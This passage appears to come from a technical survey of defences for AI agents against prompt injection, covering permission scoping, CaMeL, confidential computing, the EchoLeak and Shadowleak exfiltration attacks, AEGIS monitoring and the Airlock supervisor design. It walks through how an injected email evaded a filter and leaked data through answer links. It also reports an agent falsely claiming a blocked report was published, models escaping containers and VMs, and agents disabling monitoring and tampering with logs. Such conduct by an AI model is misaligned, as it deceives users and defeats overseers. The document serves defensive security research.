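Suppose the user wants a failing test repaired. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted an injection in the test output that instructs the agent to change a file of signing keys. A single policy for the whole task would allow this change, because it has to allow the source code changes that the repair needs. Under CapScope, the sub-agent that reads the poisoned output has no permission to change source files.

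Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They placed injections in five kinds of text, including documentation and test output, and ran each case three times under each of four policies, for a total of 300 runs, or 75 per policy.

| Policy | Runs in which the injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
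| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions had almost no effect, because the injected actions would be normal in some other maintenance job. CapScope limited what a hijacked model could do, but didn't make the model harder to hijack. The model attempted the injected action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs, and the permissions kept it from taking effect in all but three. In those three, the injection was in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent loads automatically. The orchestrator reads that file and also requests the sub-agents' permissions, so an injection there may influence which permissions it requests, up to the ceiling.

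CapScope completed as many repairs as the single task policy, and four fewer than the agent without restrictions. Only two of its seven failures came from a ceiling that left out a necessary permission. In two more, the sub-agent that ran the tests worked out the correct repair but couldn't make it, and the job never passed to the sub-agent that could. The other three runs had working code but ran out of time. The average run took more than twice as long as without restrictions, partly because a hijacked sub-agent often repeated a request that CapScope had refused. A person watching could have ended those loops, but the experiment didn't include one.

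These counts can't be compared with Singh and Srinivasa's because the model, tasks and attacks were all different. The CapScope test used injections meant to make the agent run a program or write a file, not send out a secret. Bouras and colleagues say that their system does not protect confidentiality. Some permitted commands can read files outside a sub-agent's assigned folders, and a permitted test command runs whatever code the project contains, so CapScope still needs a sandbox around it. If one sub-agent is allowed to both read the secrets file and publish the status report, CapScope does not check what the report contains.

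### Controlling what a permitted request carries

Progent, introduced by Shi and colleagues in 2025, comes closer to doing that. Its rules cover both a tool's name and its arguments (the values that the model fills in), so a rule could allow email only to certain recipients or restrict a field to a few approved values. A language model drafts the rules, and ordinary software enforces them. During the task, the system can tighten the rules by itself but needs approval to loosen them.

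Singh and Srinivasa report that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Rules like Progent's work best on arguments with few legitimate values. But the body of a status report is free text, and a rule that inspects it for secrets has the same weakness as the content check.

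CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, tracks where data came from instead of checking what it looks like. One model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. Another model can process that text, but the program treats its output only as data, so the output cannot add steps. The software that runs the program labels each value with where it may go and checks the labels before every tool call. A value computed from the secrets file would carry the file's restrictions, so altering the secret would not get it past the check.

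Singh and Srinivasa report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The gap could be wider for coding. In the status-report task, the user tells the agent to follow a procedure in one of the project's files. CaMeL's design prevents the agent from taking instructions from such a file, whether or not the procedure is malicious. Wang and colleagues found the same difficulty with other strict defences. Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's tests covered web and email agents, but not programming.

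*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds both kinds of authorization into the software that runs an agent. One check decides whether the agent may perform an operation, and another decides whether data with particular labels may go to a particular recipient. Passing one check never makes up for failing the other. Some sensitive data can leave only if a person approves that exact content for that recipient, and each approval covers a single release. This is much more specific than approving a host for a session, but the extra approval prompts add a risk of approval fatigue.

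### The six kinds of damage

Singh and Srinivasa measured disclosure and alteration directly, but only for the marked secret and the protected files. An injection that made the agent delete the rest of the project would not have counted as harm. The sandbox would not have prevented the deletion either, because the agent must be able to change those files to do its work.

The protected files were workflow definitions, which a code-hosting service runs automatically when a project changes. Altering one is therefore also a form of persistence. Making the files read-only protected them more reliably than the guard's rules about paths. The experiment did not test persistence through ordinary source files or an agent's memory.

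No task involved a user's account or a second agent. A mediator that held the user's login could misuse the account as it misused its network access here, by checking only a request's destination before acting on it. It could also help an attack spread, because an upload can carry an injection to any agent that later reads the status service. The fixed message format would prevent this spread because it leaves no room for other content.

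Blocking a request also led the agent to give false answers. After each of the four refusals under the exact format, the agent didn't try again and told the user that it had published the report, although the server had received nothing. Two of those four runs contained no attack, so even without one, a user who relied on the agent's summary would have wrongly believed that the report was published.

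## Isolating the hardware that runs the model, and the EchoLeak attack on Copilot

The controls in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment acted on requests that the model had already produced. Confidential computing applies earlier, while the model is running. It runs the model in a TEE, so that whoever controls the machine cannot read or alter the computation.

A program normally has to decrypt data before working on it, so encrypted disks and network connections don't stop a cloud provider's administrator from copying a prompt, an answer or the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) out of memory. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) cause far less slowdown. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and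 Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations already used confidential computing in production and 57% said they were testing it.

### How a confidential virtual machine starts

An ordinary VM, like the one that ran Cowork's code, protects the host from the guest. A confidential VM also protects the guest from the host. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. They differ in detail but follow roughly the same sequence:

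1. The cloud provider's hypervisor creates the VM, and the processor gives it a memory key of its own. The hypervisor never receives this key.
2. As the VM's software loads, the hardware measures it, producing a fingerprint that would be different if the software were different.
3. From then on, a circuit in the processor encrypts everything the VM writes to its private memory and decrypts it on the way back. Software on the host that reads this memory gets only scrambled data, and the hardware detects tampering.
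4. The customer requests attestation. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a key that the customer can trace back to the manufacturer, and the customer's software compares the fingerprint with the expected one.
5. If the two match, the customer sends the VM its secrets, such as passwords or a proprietary model.

This order keeps secrets out of the VM until the customer has checked it. TEEs protect secrecy and integrity but not availability, because the hypervisor still controls when the VM runs and how much memory it gets. A hostile operator can therefore shut the VM down.

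Arm has a similar design, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), for phones and other devices as well as servers. Its confidential VMs are called realms. The hypervisor still manages the realms' resources, but a small program called the Realm Management Monitor checks what the hypervisor does to them, and the hardware blocks ordinary software from accessing their memory. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) report in *AgenTEE* that the monitor has about 27,000 lines of code, so it has fewer places for a serious bug than the 300,000-line hypervisor, which customers no longer have to trust. No commercial CCA hardware existed when they wrote, so they tested an agent on a prototype and measured a slowdown of less than 5.15%.

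### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). A confidential VM would normally treat a GPU as an untrusted device, like a disk, and send it only encrypted data, which works for storage but not for calculation. NVIDIA's confidential mode, which first appeared in the H100 generation, brings the GPU inside the protected boundary.

NVIDIA has published little about how the mode works, and most of the software is closed-source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. The GPU first starts firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the confidential VM and a security processor on the GPU then agree on encryption keys. The GPU also produces its own attestation report, signed with a key derived from an identity built into the chip.

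When the VM sends data to the GPU, it encrypts the data and puts it in a buffer that the host can read. The GPU reads the data from the buffer and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The data has to be unencrypted there for the GPU to compute with it, and access controls keep the host out of that region.

The GPU's protection depends on the VM, which has full control over the GPU's configuration. An attacker who takes over the VM therefore undermines the security of both.

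| Feature | Adversary it is built against |
|---|---|
| Encrypted VM memory | A cloud operator, or someone who has taken over the hypervisor, reading the customer's data |
| Integrity checks on memory | Host software that alters the data or replaces it with an older copy |
| Encrypted link between processor and GPU | Someone with control of the host who watches or changes the traffic |
| Protected GPU memory | Host software or another customer's program reading the GPU |
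| Attestation | An operator who runs different software from what the customer was promised |

Sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its wiring, are outside what these designs promise to withstand.

The adversaries in the table do not include someone who writes a document that the model reads. Forough and colleagues state that confidential computing does not prevent the effects of prompt injection.

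### What the protection costs

Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. The table gives the share of normal throughput (text generated per second) that each system lost in confidential mode. The newest figures are from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The figures for a single H100 in a commercial cloud are from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

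| Measured by | Hardware | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors, no GPU | Llama 2 | Under 10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language model | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
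| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith report throughput drops of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the lost throughput by throughput in confidential mode. Dividing by normal throughput, as in the other rows, gives 15.0% and 17.5%. Users also waited 22 to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. The larger model reached its maximum load sooner in confidential mode, so the researchers suggest planning for 15 to 25% more capacity.

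Asad and Grunseid's measurements help explain the spread. In confidential mode, the GPU calculates about as fast as it normally does, and most of the delay comes from communicating with it. Sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.5. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third.

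Software can avoid most of this by recording a long series of commands once and replaying it as a single unit. In a synthetic test, that cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The 34–39% loss in the table has a related cause. Standard software copies each new token back from the GPU while the next calculation runs, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch removed the wait.

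With several GPUs, the traffic between them is also encrypted, which adds overhead that patches cannot remove. This overhead explains the remaining performance loss of a few per cent when answering requests, and a loss of 10 to 13% in training, where the GPUs exchange much more data.

A well-tuned service can therefore probably run in confidential mode and lose only a few per cent of its capacity, while one that simply turns the mode on may lose a third. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have a commercial interest in the lower figure, though they say NVIDIA has reported similar results. None of these studies tested whether the protection holds, and Wang, Waqas and Smith even ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, switched off.

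### An email that made Copilot disclose data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When a user asks a question, it searches the emails, documents and chats she is allowed to see and adds the relevant ones to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team told Microsoft that an attacker could use this search against the user by sending a single email. The team named the attack EchoLeak, and it is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025 and Aim published its report on 11 June.

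In general terms, the attack had five stages:

1. The attacker sent the victim an email containing an injection. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, the text was worded as if addressed to a person, which got it past Microsoft's filter for such attacks.
2. Later, the user asked Copilot a question about her work. Copilot's search returned the attacker's email along with genuine material.
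3. The model processed all of this as one text, and the injection led it to pick out sensitive data from the rest of the context.
4. The model's answer contained a link or an image whose web address included the data.
5. A request to that address delivered the data to a server where the attacker could read it.

Journalists called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. She did have to use Copilot, but users can hardly be expected to avoid that. Whether a click is necessary depends on how the data leaves in the last stage. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the familiar form of the attack, in which the data leaves when the user clicks a link. An image needs no click if the program displaying the answer loads it automatically.

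The attack put at risk everything Copilot could access for that user. Cybersecurity Dive lists chat histories, OneDrive and SharePoint documents, and Teams conversations, and reports that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed until shortly before the disclosure. Copilot's access rules let people see only their own files, but this didn't help because Copilot was another confused deputy, acting for a user entitled to those files.

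### Microsoft's response

Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed the flaw there, so customers had nothing to install. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company first tried to block the attack's routes in each affected application, without success. Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready in April but delayed it when engineers found more flaws in May.

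A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Aim's report had allowed the company to deal with the problem "before our customers were impacted". Microsoft also said it knew of no attack that had used the flaw. Both statements rest on Microsoft's own records, where such a theft might look like an ordinary question and answer, but nothing published contradicts them.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both ratings describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no user action.

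In 2026, Microsoft reported two more information-disclosure flaws in Copilot. *CVE-2026-42824* describes a command-injection flaw through which an outsider could obtain information. The second advisory is *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated both flaws.

### Whether a TEE would have changed any stage

Suppose Microsoft had run Copilot's model in a confidential VM with a protected GPU, and the user's employer had checked the attestation before sending any data.

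| Stage | What the TEE would have done | A control that might have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Nothing, since the mail system accepts it like any other | A filter for injections, though Microsoft's missed this one |
| Copilot retrieves it | Hidden the email and the documents from the operator | A rule that leaves out mail from strangers when private files are in the context |
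| The model reads it | Made sure that nobody on the host altered the calculation | A model that ignores the injection |
| The answer contains a link or image | Delivered the answer intact | Removing outside links and images from answers |
| A request carries the data out | Nothing, since the data has already left the TEE | An allowlist for the addresses that answers can load |

The TEE would have changed none of the five stages.

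Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A trusted computer can certify that Output = Program(Input), meaning that a particular program produced a particular result from a particular input, but it does not certify that the input is true or harmless. In EchoLeak, the program was Copilot's software and model, and the input included the attacker's email. The certificate would have been correct even though the output contained the user's data.

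Attestation would also have reported a healthy system, because the fingerprint records the software loaded at the start, and EchoLeak didn't modify any software. Forough and colleagues point out that even a model sabotaged during training would pass, provided the sabotage happened before the hardware took the fingerprint.

Attestation could still have been modestly useful. If the software in the TEE includes a filter that removes outside images from answers, attestation lets a customer verify that the provider is running it instead of relying on the provider's promise. The protection comes from the filter, however, which would work just as well on ordinary hardware.

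A similar attack on ChatGPT shows that the data need not pass through the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Shadowleak, in which hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's research feature search a connected Gmail account and visit a web address containing what it found. Here too, the service's own software made the request, as it was built to do. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or network could have missed it. OpenAI received a report of the problem in June 2025 and fixed it in early August.

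### Attesting to behaviour instead

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, start from the same problem, that a hijacked agent has valid credentials and passes every identity check. They propose attesting to what an agent does, and have built AEGIS, a system for the large shared computers that scientists use.

Before a job starts, AEGIS sets limits on the files the agent may open, the servers it may contact and the amount of data it may send. A monitor on each machine records the agent's system calls and regularly sends signed reports to a central verifier. If the agent breaks a limit, AEGIS can slow the job, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

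In their tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack they had implemented and raised no false alarms on harmless jobs. The limits alone accounted for 75% of the detections, and matching against patterns of known attacks accounted for the rest. Four kinds of attack is a small sample, and an attacker who knew the patterns could try to avoid them. The monitor also reports only about once a second, so an attacker might extract a small secret before the system reacts.

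Despite the name, this is closer to the egress controls and guards in earlier sections than to hardware attestation. It might not have caught EchoLeak, because Copilot read only files it was allowed to read and the data left as part of an answer. A limit would have had to cover the links in that answer.

### The strongest case for hardware isolation

EchoLeak is an unfavourable test for a TEE because the attacker had no access to the machine. Other attacks on AI systems do involve the machine, and some can be combined with prompt injection.

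**Flaws in the serving software.** The program that receives prompts and passes them to the model can have bugs, like any other software. An attacker might send an input, such as a malformed image, that makes this program run the attacker's code. This attack doesn't depend on the model following any instruction in the input.

If that program runs in a confidential VM, the attacker gets everything in the VM, which may include other users' prompts, and can also reconfigure the GPU. Attestation may not reveal the takeover, because the launch measurement hasn't changed. But even if the attacker then escapes the VM and takes over the host, they can't read the memory of other customers' confidential VMs. In an ordinary cloud, control of the host would expose the memory of every customer's VM.

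Once a fix exists, attestation lets customers refuse to send data to a server whose fingerprint matches the vulnerable version, so they don't have to trust the provider's word that it has installed the update.

Protected systems can still have flaws. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on designs that save time by keeping only part of a model in a TEE. As a shortcut, these designs reused secret values, which let the researchers recover the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes. Protecting the whole model is slower but avoids this weakness.

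Cloud providers can save money by running several customers' programs on one GPU, but this can expose one customer's data to another. Forough and colleagues describe a published flaw, LeftoverLocals, that let one program read data another program's model had left in GPU memory and reconstruct an entire conversation from it. The attack required no prompt injection, and filters on prompts or tool calls would not have detected it.

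NVIDIA's confidential mode addresses this more directly than anything in the earlier sections. According to Gu and colleagues, the provider typically assigns a physical GPU to one confidential VM, and other customers' programs cannot read the GPU's protected region. But Forough and colleagues call the protection against neighbouring customers partial. Timing, competition for shared components and traces left in a GPU can still reveal something about another customer's work. A provider that gives every customer a separate GPU also loses the savings from sharing.

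Someone who controls an unprotected host can get the same effect as a prompt injection by changing the prompt in memory or altering a tool's result on its way to the model. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a subtler attack on the key-value cache, where the serving software stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Tampering with the cache can steer the model while the visible prompt stays the same. A TEE blocks such changes in memory, and encrypted connections to the tools can protect results in transit.

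Keeping the agent's standing instructions secret may also help a little against ordinary injections. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a partial leak of an agent's instructions made it easier to write an injection tailored to that agent. Their own system puts the agent, the model and outside applications in separate realms, so that the phone's operating system cannot read any of them. (Some designs go further and use TEEs to confine the agent itself.)

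A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the operator's special advantages, but the operator can still email the agent a prompt injection, as any stranger could. If the agent follows the injection and posts its credentials to the operator's server, encrypting the agent's memory does not protect the credentials.

### The six kinds of damage

Hardware isolation protects data from the cloud operator, the host's software and, to a lesser extent, other customers. It does not stop a hijacked model from disclosing data, as the stages of EchoLeak show. A company that worries mainly about its cloud provider may find the protection worth losing a few per cent of throughput, but it would still need to control what the model retrieves and where its answers can send data.

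Integrity checks keep host software from altering data in the memory of a trusted execution environment (TEE). Files are usually stored outside that memory, and a hijacked agent running inside a TEE can still change them if it has permission. The EchoLeak attack copied data but did not alter any.

The agent's passwords and tokens are safer in a TEE than in ordinary memory, because an administrator cannot copy them. But a hijacked agent can still misuse the user's accounts, because it sends the services valid credentials and its software still passes attestation.

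Restarting a confidential VM from a known image removes malicious code that someone added while the VM was running, but not an injection stored in a mailbox or in the agent's long-term memory. A hostile host can also restore an old snapshot of stored data, which could bring back a malicious note that the user had deleted. Designers need a separate mechanism to detect such rollbacks.

Confidential VMs limit how far an attack can spread from a compromised host to the customers on it, but they do little to stop prompt injections from spreading through text. One agent can still pass an injection to another after the two have verified each other's attestation and encrypted their connection.

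Attestation prevents a provider from secretly substituting a cheaper or altered model. But an answer corrupted by prompt injection carries the same valid signature as a correct one, so a user who doesn't know what the signature covers may trust it too much.

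## Airlock, which puts the agent and its supervisor in separate protected machines

A single TEE does not limit what a hijacked agent can do, but two can if one runs the agent and the other checks its requests. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a prototype of this design built at Imperial College London and Microsoft. The agent runs in one confidential VM, and its supervisor, the program that decides which of the agent's file and network requests to allow, runs in another.

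### Why the supervisor needs its own machine

Most agent products run the supervisor on the same computer as the agent. Claude Code's network proxy, for example, is an ordinary program on the developer's machine. Text in a document cannot make such a program break its rules, but a hijacked agent can write and run code that attacks it. If that code takes over the kernel, it controls every program the kernel runs, including the supervisor. The attacker can then rewrite the policy, copy the credentials the supervisor holds and edit the log.

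According to the industry coalition CoSAI (2026), one capable model escaped a container during an evaluation in 2026. Another escaped ordinary VMs that year, which led Schneier (2026) to conclude in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that a VM will not contain such an agent.

What happens to the supervisor depends on where it runs:

| Arrangement | The agent takes over the kernel beneath it | Someone takes over the host |
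|---|---|---|
| Agent in a container, supervisor on the same host | Supervisor falls | Supervisor falls |
| Agent in an ordinary VM, supervisor on the host | Supervisor survives unless the agent also escapes the VM | Supervisor falls |
| Agent and supervisor in one confidential VM | Supervisor falls | Supervisor survives |
| Agent and supervisor in separate confidential VMs | Supervisor survives | Supervisor survives |

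Only the last arrangement, which Airlock uses, protects the supervisor in both situations. "Survives" means that nobody can read or alter the supervisor's memory, although a hostile host can still switch the supervisor off.

### OpenShell, the software that Airlock adapts

Abdollahi and colleagues did not write a new supervisor. They adapted OpenShell, the open-source NVIDIA product that Singh and Srinivasa tested with their mediator. It has four main parts:

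- The gateway is the part that users deal with. Through it they create an agent, supply its policies and credentials, and exchange messages with it.
- The supervisor checks each outgoing connection against the policy, adds credentials and opens the real connection.
- The sandbox holds the agent and a small program called the broker, which intercepts the agent's attempts to use the network and forwards them to the supervisor. The broker also limits the agent's file access with Landlock.
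- The compute driver starts the sandbox and the supervisor, for example in two containers, and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but users can change the network rules while the agent runs. An agent that runs into a limit can propose a policy change, which the user accepts or refuses. This is convenient, but it adds another approval prompt, and a hijacked agent could word the proposal persuasively.

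When NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026, it said that agents cannot override its constraints, "even if compromised". That is a fair claim about a hijacked model, because the rules are outside the agent's process and no wording in the model's output changes them. The claim is too strong for an agent that attacks the kernel, because two containers on one host share a kernel, and an agent that takes it over also controls the supervisor in the other container.

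### Two machines with one channel between them

Airlock moves device simulation from the host to the VM that holds the supervisor (the Airlock VM). The agent's VM has no network card or disk it can use independently. It has two simulated devices, one for network-style connections and one for files, and programs in the Airlock VM serve both. These devices look standard to the agent's software, so OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex can run unmodified.

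The Realm Management Monitor, the small trusted program in Arm's CCA, keeps the agent from opening any other route. Airlock modifies it and sets up the channel as follows:

1. Each VM gives the monitor a policy that identifies the other VM by its fingerprint.
2. The monitor compares those fingerprints with its own measurements and checks that the two policies agree.
3. It gives both VMs access to a shared region of memory, 32 megabytes in the prototype, that the host cannot read.
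4. It removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host and refuses to let it share more.

Neither VM can change its policy afterwards, and neither can the host. An attacker who fully controls the kernel in the agent's VM can therefore still communicate only with the Airlock VM. The policy is part of the Airlock VM's attestation, so an outsider can check that the restriction is in place.

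File requests go through the same channel. The Airlock VM stores the agent VM's whole file system and checks each request before carrying it out. OpenShell's Landlock rules remain as an inner layer, but they don't cover the broker or the other programs in the agent's VM. The outer check covers all of them. It also refuses to follow symbolic links out of the folder the Airlock VM has shared.

The outer check, however, relies on the kernel in the agent's VM to report which account made each request. The user's own file policy applies to the sandbox's account, while built-in rules cover the root account. An attacker who controlled the kernel could presumably avoid the user's stricter policy by labeling the agent's requests as root's. The built-in rules would still apply, because the attacker cannot reach the program that enforces them.

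### One web request from the agent to the network

Suppose a user asks the agent to look up an unpaid invoice on a supplier's website. The site requires an access token, and the user has approved the site in the network policy.

1. The agent's software tries to open a connection and includes a token in its request. The token is a meaningless placeholder, because the agent never receives the real one.
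2. The broker intercepts the attempt and forwards it to the supervisor. The data goes into the shared memory, and the monitor notifies the Airlock VM without involving the host.
3. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of request with the policy. If the policy doesn't allow them, the request ends here.
4. The Airlock VM writes a record of the new connection to a log on a remote service and waits for a signed receipt.
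5. The connection opens through the Airlock VM's own network card, and the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real token.
6. The website's reply travels back through the supervisor and the shared memory to the agent.

A hijacked agent could disable the broker but would gain nothing, because there is no network card behind it. The agent could also forge requests in the broker's name, but the supervisor treats everything from the broker as untrusted and checks it all in the same way. The supervisor starts the connection to the broker and accepts none from the agent's VM, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to reach the supervisor.

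Claude Code's credential masking uses the same placeholder technique, but its proxy runs on the developer's machine, where an attacker who took over the kernel could read the real token. In Airlock, that attacker would find only the placeholder. A website could still leak the token by repeating it in a reply. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with credentials that are useless when copied.

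### A log that outlives the machine that wrote it

Abdollahi and colleagues report that some agents in recent incidents disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. In Airlock, the agent's VM has no connection to the logging program. The log records policies, file requests, new connections, and everything that leaves the Airlock VM. This includes name lookups, through which data leaked from AgentCore's sandbox mode.

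Each record contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the one before it, so if an old record is changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. By default, the logging program sends a batch of records every two seconds to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never alters or removes old ones. If nothing has happened, the program still adds a record every ten seconds, so that an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

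Most actions don't wait for the remote service, but a new HTTPS connection does because it can't be undone. An attacker who took over the Airlock VM could erase or falsify only the records written after the takeover and, for actions that don't wait, such as file accesses, those from the last few seconds before it. Each remote entry holds at most 8 kilobytes. If a batch is larger, the entry contains a digest of the whole batch and as many full records as fit, so an attacker who deleted the local copies would also destroy the details of the remaining records.

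The log starts with the Airlock VM's attestation, which also covers the policy for the channel. A booking website could use it to check that a request comes from an agent confined under known rules. But the log records actions and not their content, so it would show that the agent contacted the supplier's website but not whether the request also contained a customer list.

### Who the attacker may be

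The threat model includes a stronger attacker than in the earlier cases. The attacker may control the agent from the start, run any code in its VM and take over that VM's kernel. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be hostile and may cooperate with the agent. Even an agent that escapes its VM and takes over the computer cannot access the Airlock VM's memory.

An agent that controlled the host might find another route to the internet. In that case, Airlock guarantees only that the agent still cannot obtain the user's credentials. The agent could send out any files it had already read.

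Airlock's security depends on the processor, its firmware, the monitor and everything in the Airlock VM, including a complete Linux kernel and the supervisor. Airlock adds only 629 lines of code to the monitor, but about 4,500 lines in the Airlock VM serve the two devices and so process data that the attacker controls. A bug in those lines could give the agent control of its supervisor. The failure of Cowork's custom proxy is a reason to take this risk seriously. Airlock's code is even newer, and the argument for its security is based on an analysis of the design rather than attempts to break it.

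The separation can also leak information. The agent's VM must occasionally contact the host, for instance to read a device's settings, and an agent working with a hostile host could encode data in those contacts or their timing. On the prototype's type of interrupt controller, the host can also see that a signal is being sent, though not its content. Hiding that requires a newer controller, which the researchers expect future Arm hardware to include.

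### Measurements on a board that imitates the hardware

Commercial processors with Arm CCA were still unavailable, so the researchers used two substitutes. They used QEMU, a program that emulates the hardware but not its speed, to test whether the system worked. They measured performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost board on which software called OpenCCA imitates the protected environment. The board lacks the memory checks that real CCA hardware performs, so the measurements are estimates of Airlock's performance overhead.

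| Test | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two VMs | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and echo | 35.3 microseconds, within one VM | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and echo | 171.8 microseconds, within one VM | 374.5 microseconds |
| Bulk transfer through a socket | Two programs in one VM | 51–70% lower throughput |
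| Reading a file already in memory | Agent's VM uses the disk directly | Within 1% |
| Small writes directly to disk | Agent's VM uses the disk directly | 13% lower throughput |
| Small writes, each confirmed on disk before the next | Agent's VM uses the disk directly | 35% lower throughput |
| Average agent task, without the log | 85.7 seconds, OpenShell in one VM | 91.4 seconds |
| Average agent task, with the log | 85.7 seconds, OpenShell in one VM | 95.0 seconds |

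Signalling is faster because the monitor delivers the notification itself. In the setup used for comparison, each notification makes the processor leave one VM, run the host's software and enter the other VM.

Bulk transfers lose half or more of their throughput, but the slowest still reached 4.1 Gbps. The board's network card carries at most 2.5 Gbps, so the channel between the VMs would rarely limit internet traffic.

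The summary figure for Airlock's loss of file-system performance, under 15%, excludes the test with confirmed writes. In that test, a typical write took 2.5 times as long because the agent's VM had to wait for the Airlock VM to put each one on the disk. Databases often write this way, so an agent that works with a local database could slow down by noticeably more than 15%.

The researchers ran 12 tasks from the WildClawBench benchmark six times on each system, using OpenClaw and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Local work, such as running commands and handling files, took a third longer per task with Airlock. The whole task took only 7% longer, because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. The log added another 3.6 seconds, nearly all of it from connections waiting for their receipts. The waits averaged 259 milliseconds, and a task opened about 15 new connections.

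These averages are rough, partly because the agent didn't follow the same path each time. On disk-heavy tasks, it happened to take fewer steps with Airlock and finished 4% sooner. Airlock also gave the agent's VM two of the three processor cores and the Airlock VM the third, whereas the comparison system shared all three. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

### What Airlock does not cover

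Abdollahi and colleagues list several problems that Airlock's guarantees do not cover. The most important for prompt injection is misuse of remote services that the policy authorises. Airlock also cannot establish the intent behind a permitted action or whether the agent's answers are right. Physical attacks, denial-of-service attacks and some covert channels are out of scope.

The theft from Cowork shows why the first exclusion matters. If Airlock's policy allowed the agent to contact Anthropic's service, the supervisor could let through the upload to the attacker's account because its destination was approved. OpenShell's policies can also restrict which parts of a service the agent may use, so a rule against file uploads could stop the theft. That rule would work equally well without a confidential VM.

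The secret in Singh and Srinivasa's status report could leak the same way. Abdollahi and colleagues say their system complements those that track where data came from, such as CaMeL.

Stored files need separate protection because CCA guards only memory. The researchers have built an early version that encrypts the disk and detects whether the host has replaced it with an older copy.

### Whether stronger hardware is worth the effort

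A serious objection to the whole approach is that most harm from prompt injection uses operations the agent has permission to perform. The data leaks from Cowork, Copilot and AgentCore described earlier all happened without an escape from a sandbox or VM. On this view, developers should focus on deciding which files and destinations the agent needs, because a stronger boundary still allows whatever a loose policy permits.

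Sandlock, a process sandbox from Multikernel, is designed with similar priorities. It can restrict web requests by type and by the part of the site they go to, as well as by address, although for encrypted traffic this works only if the program inside the sandbox trusts a certificate from Sandlock (Wang and Zheng, 2026). A developer can also divide a task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads a stranger's document has no network access and the stage with network access never receives the document.

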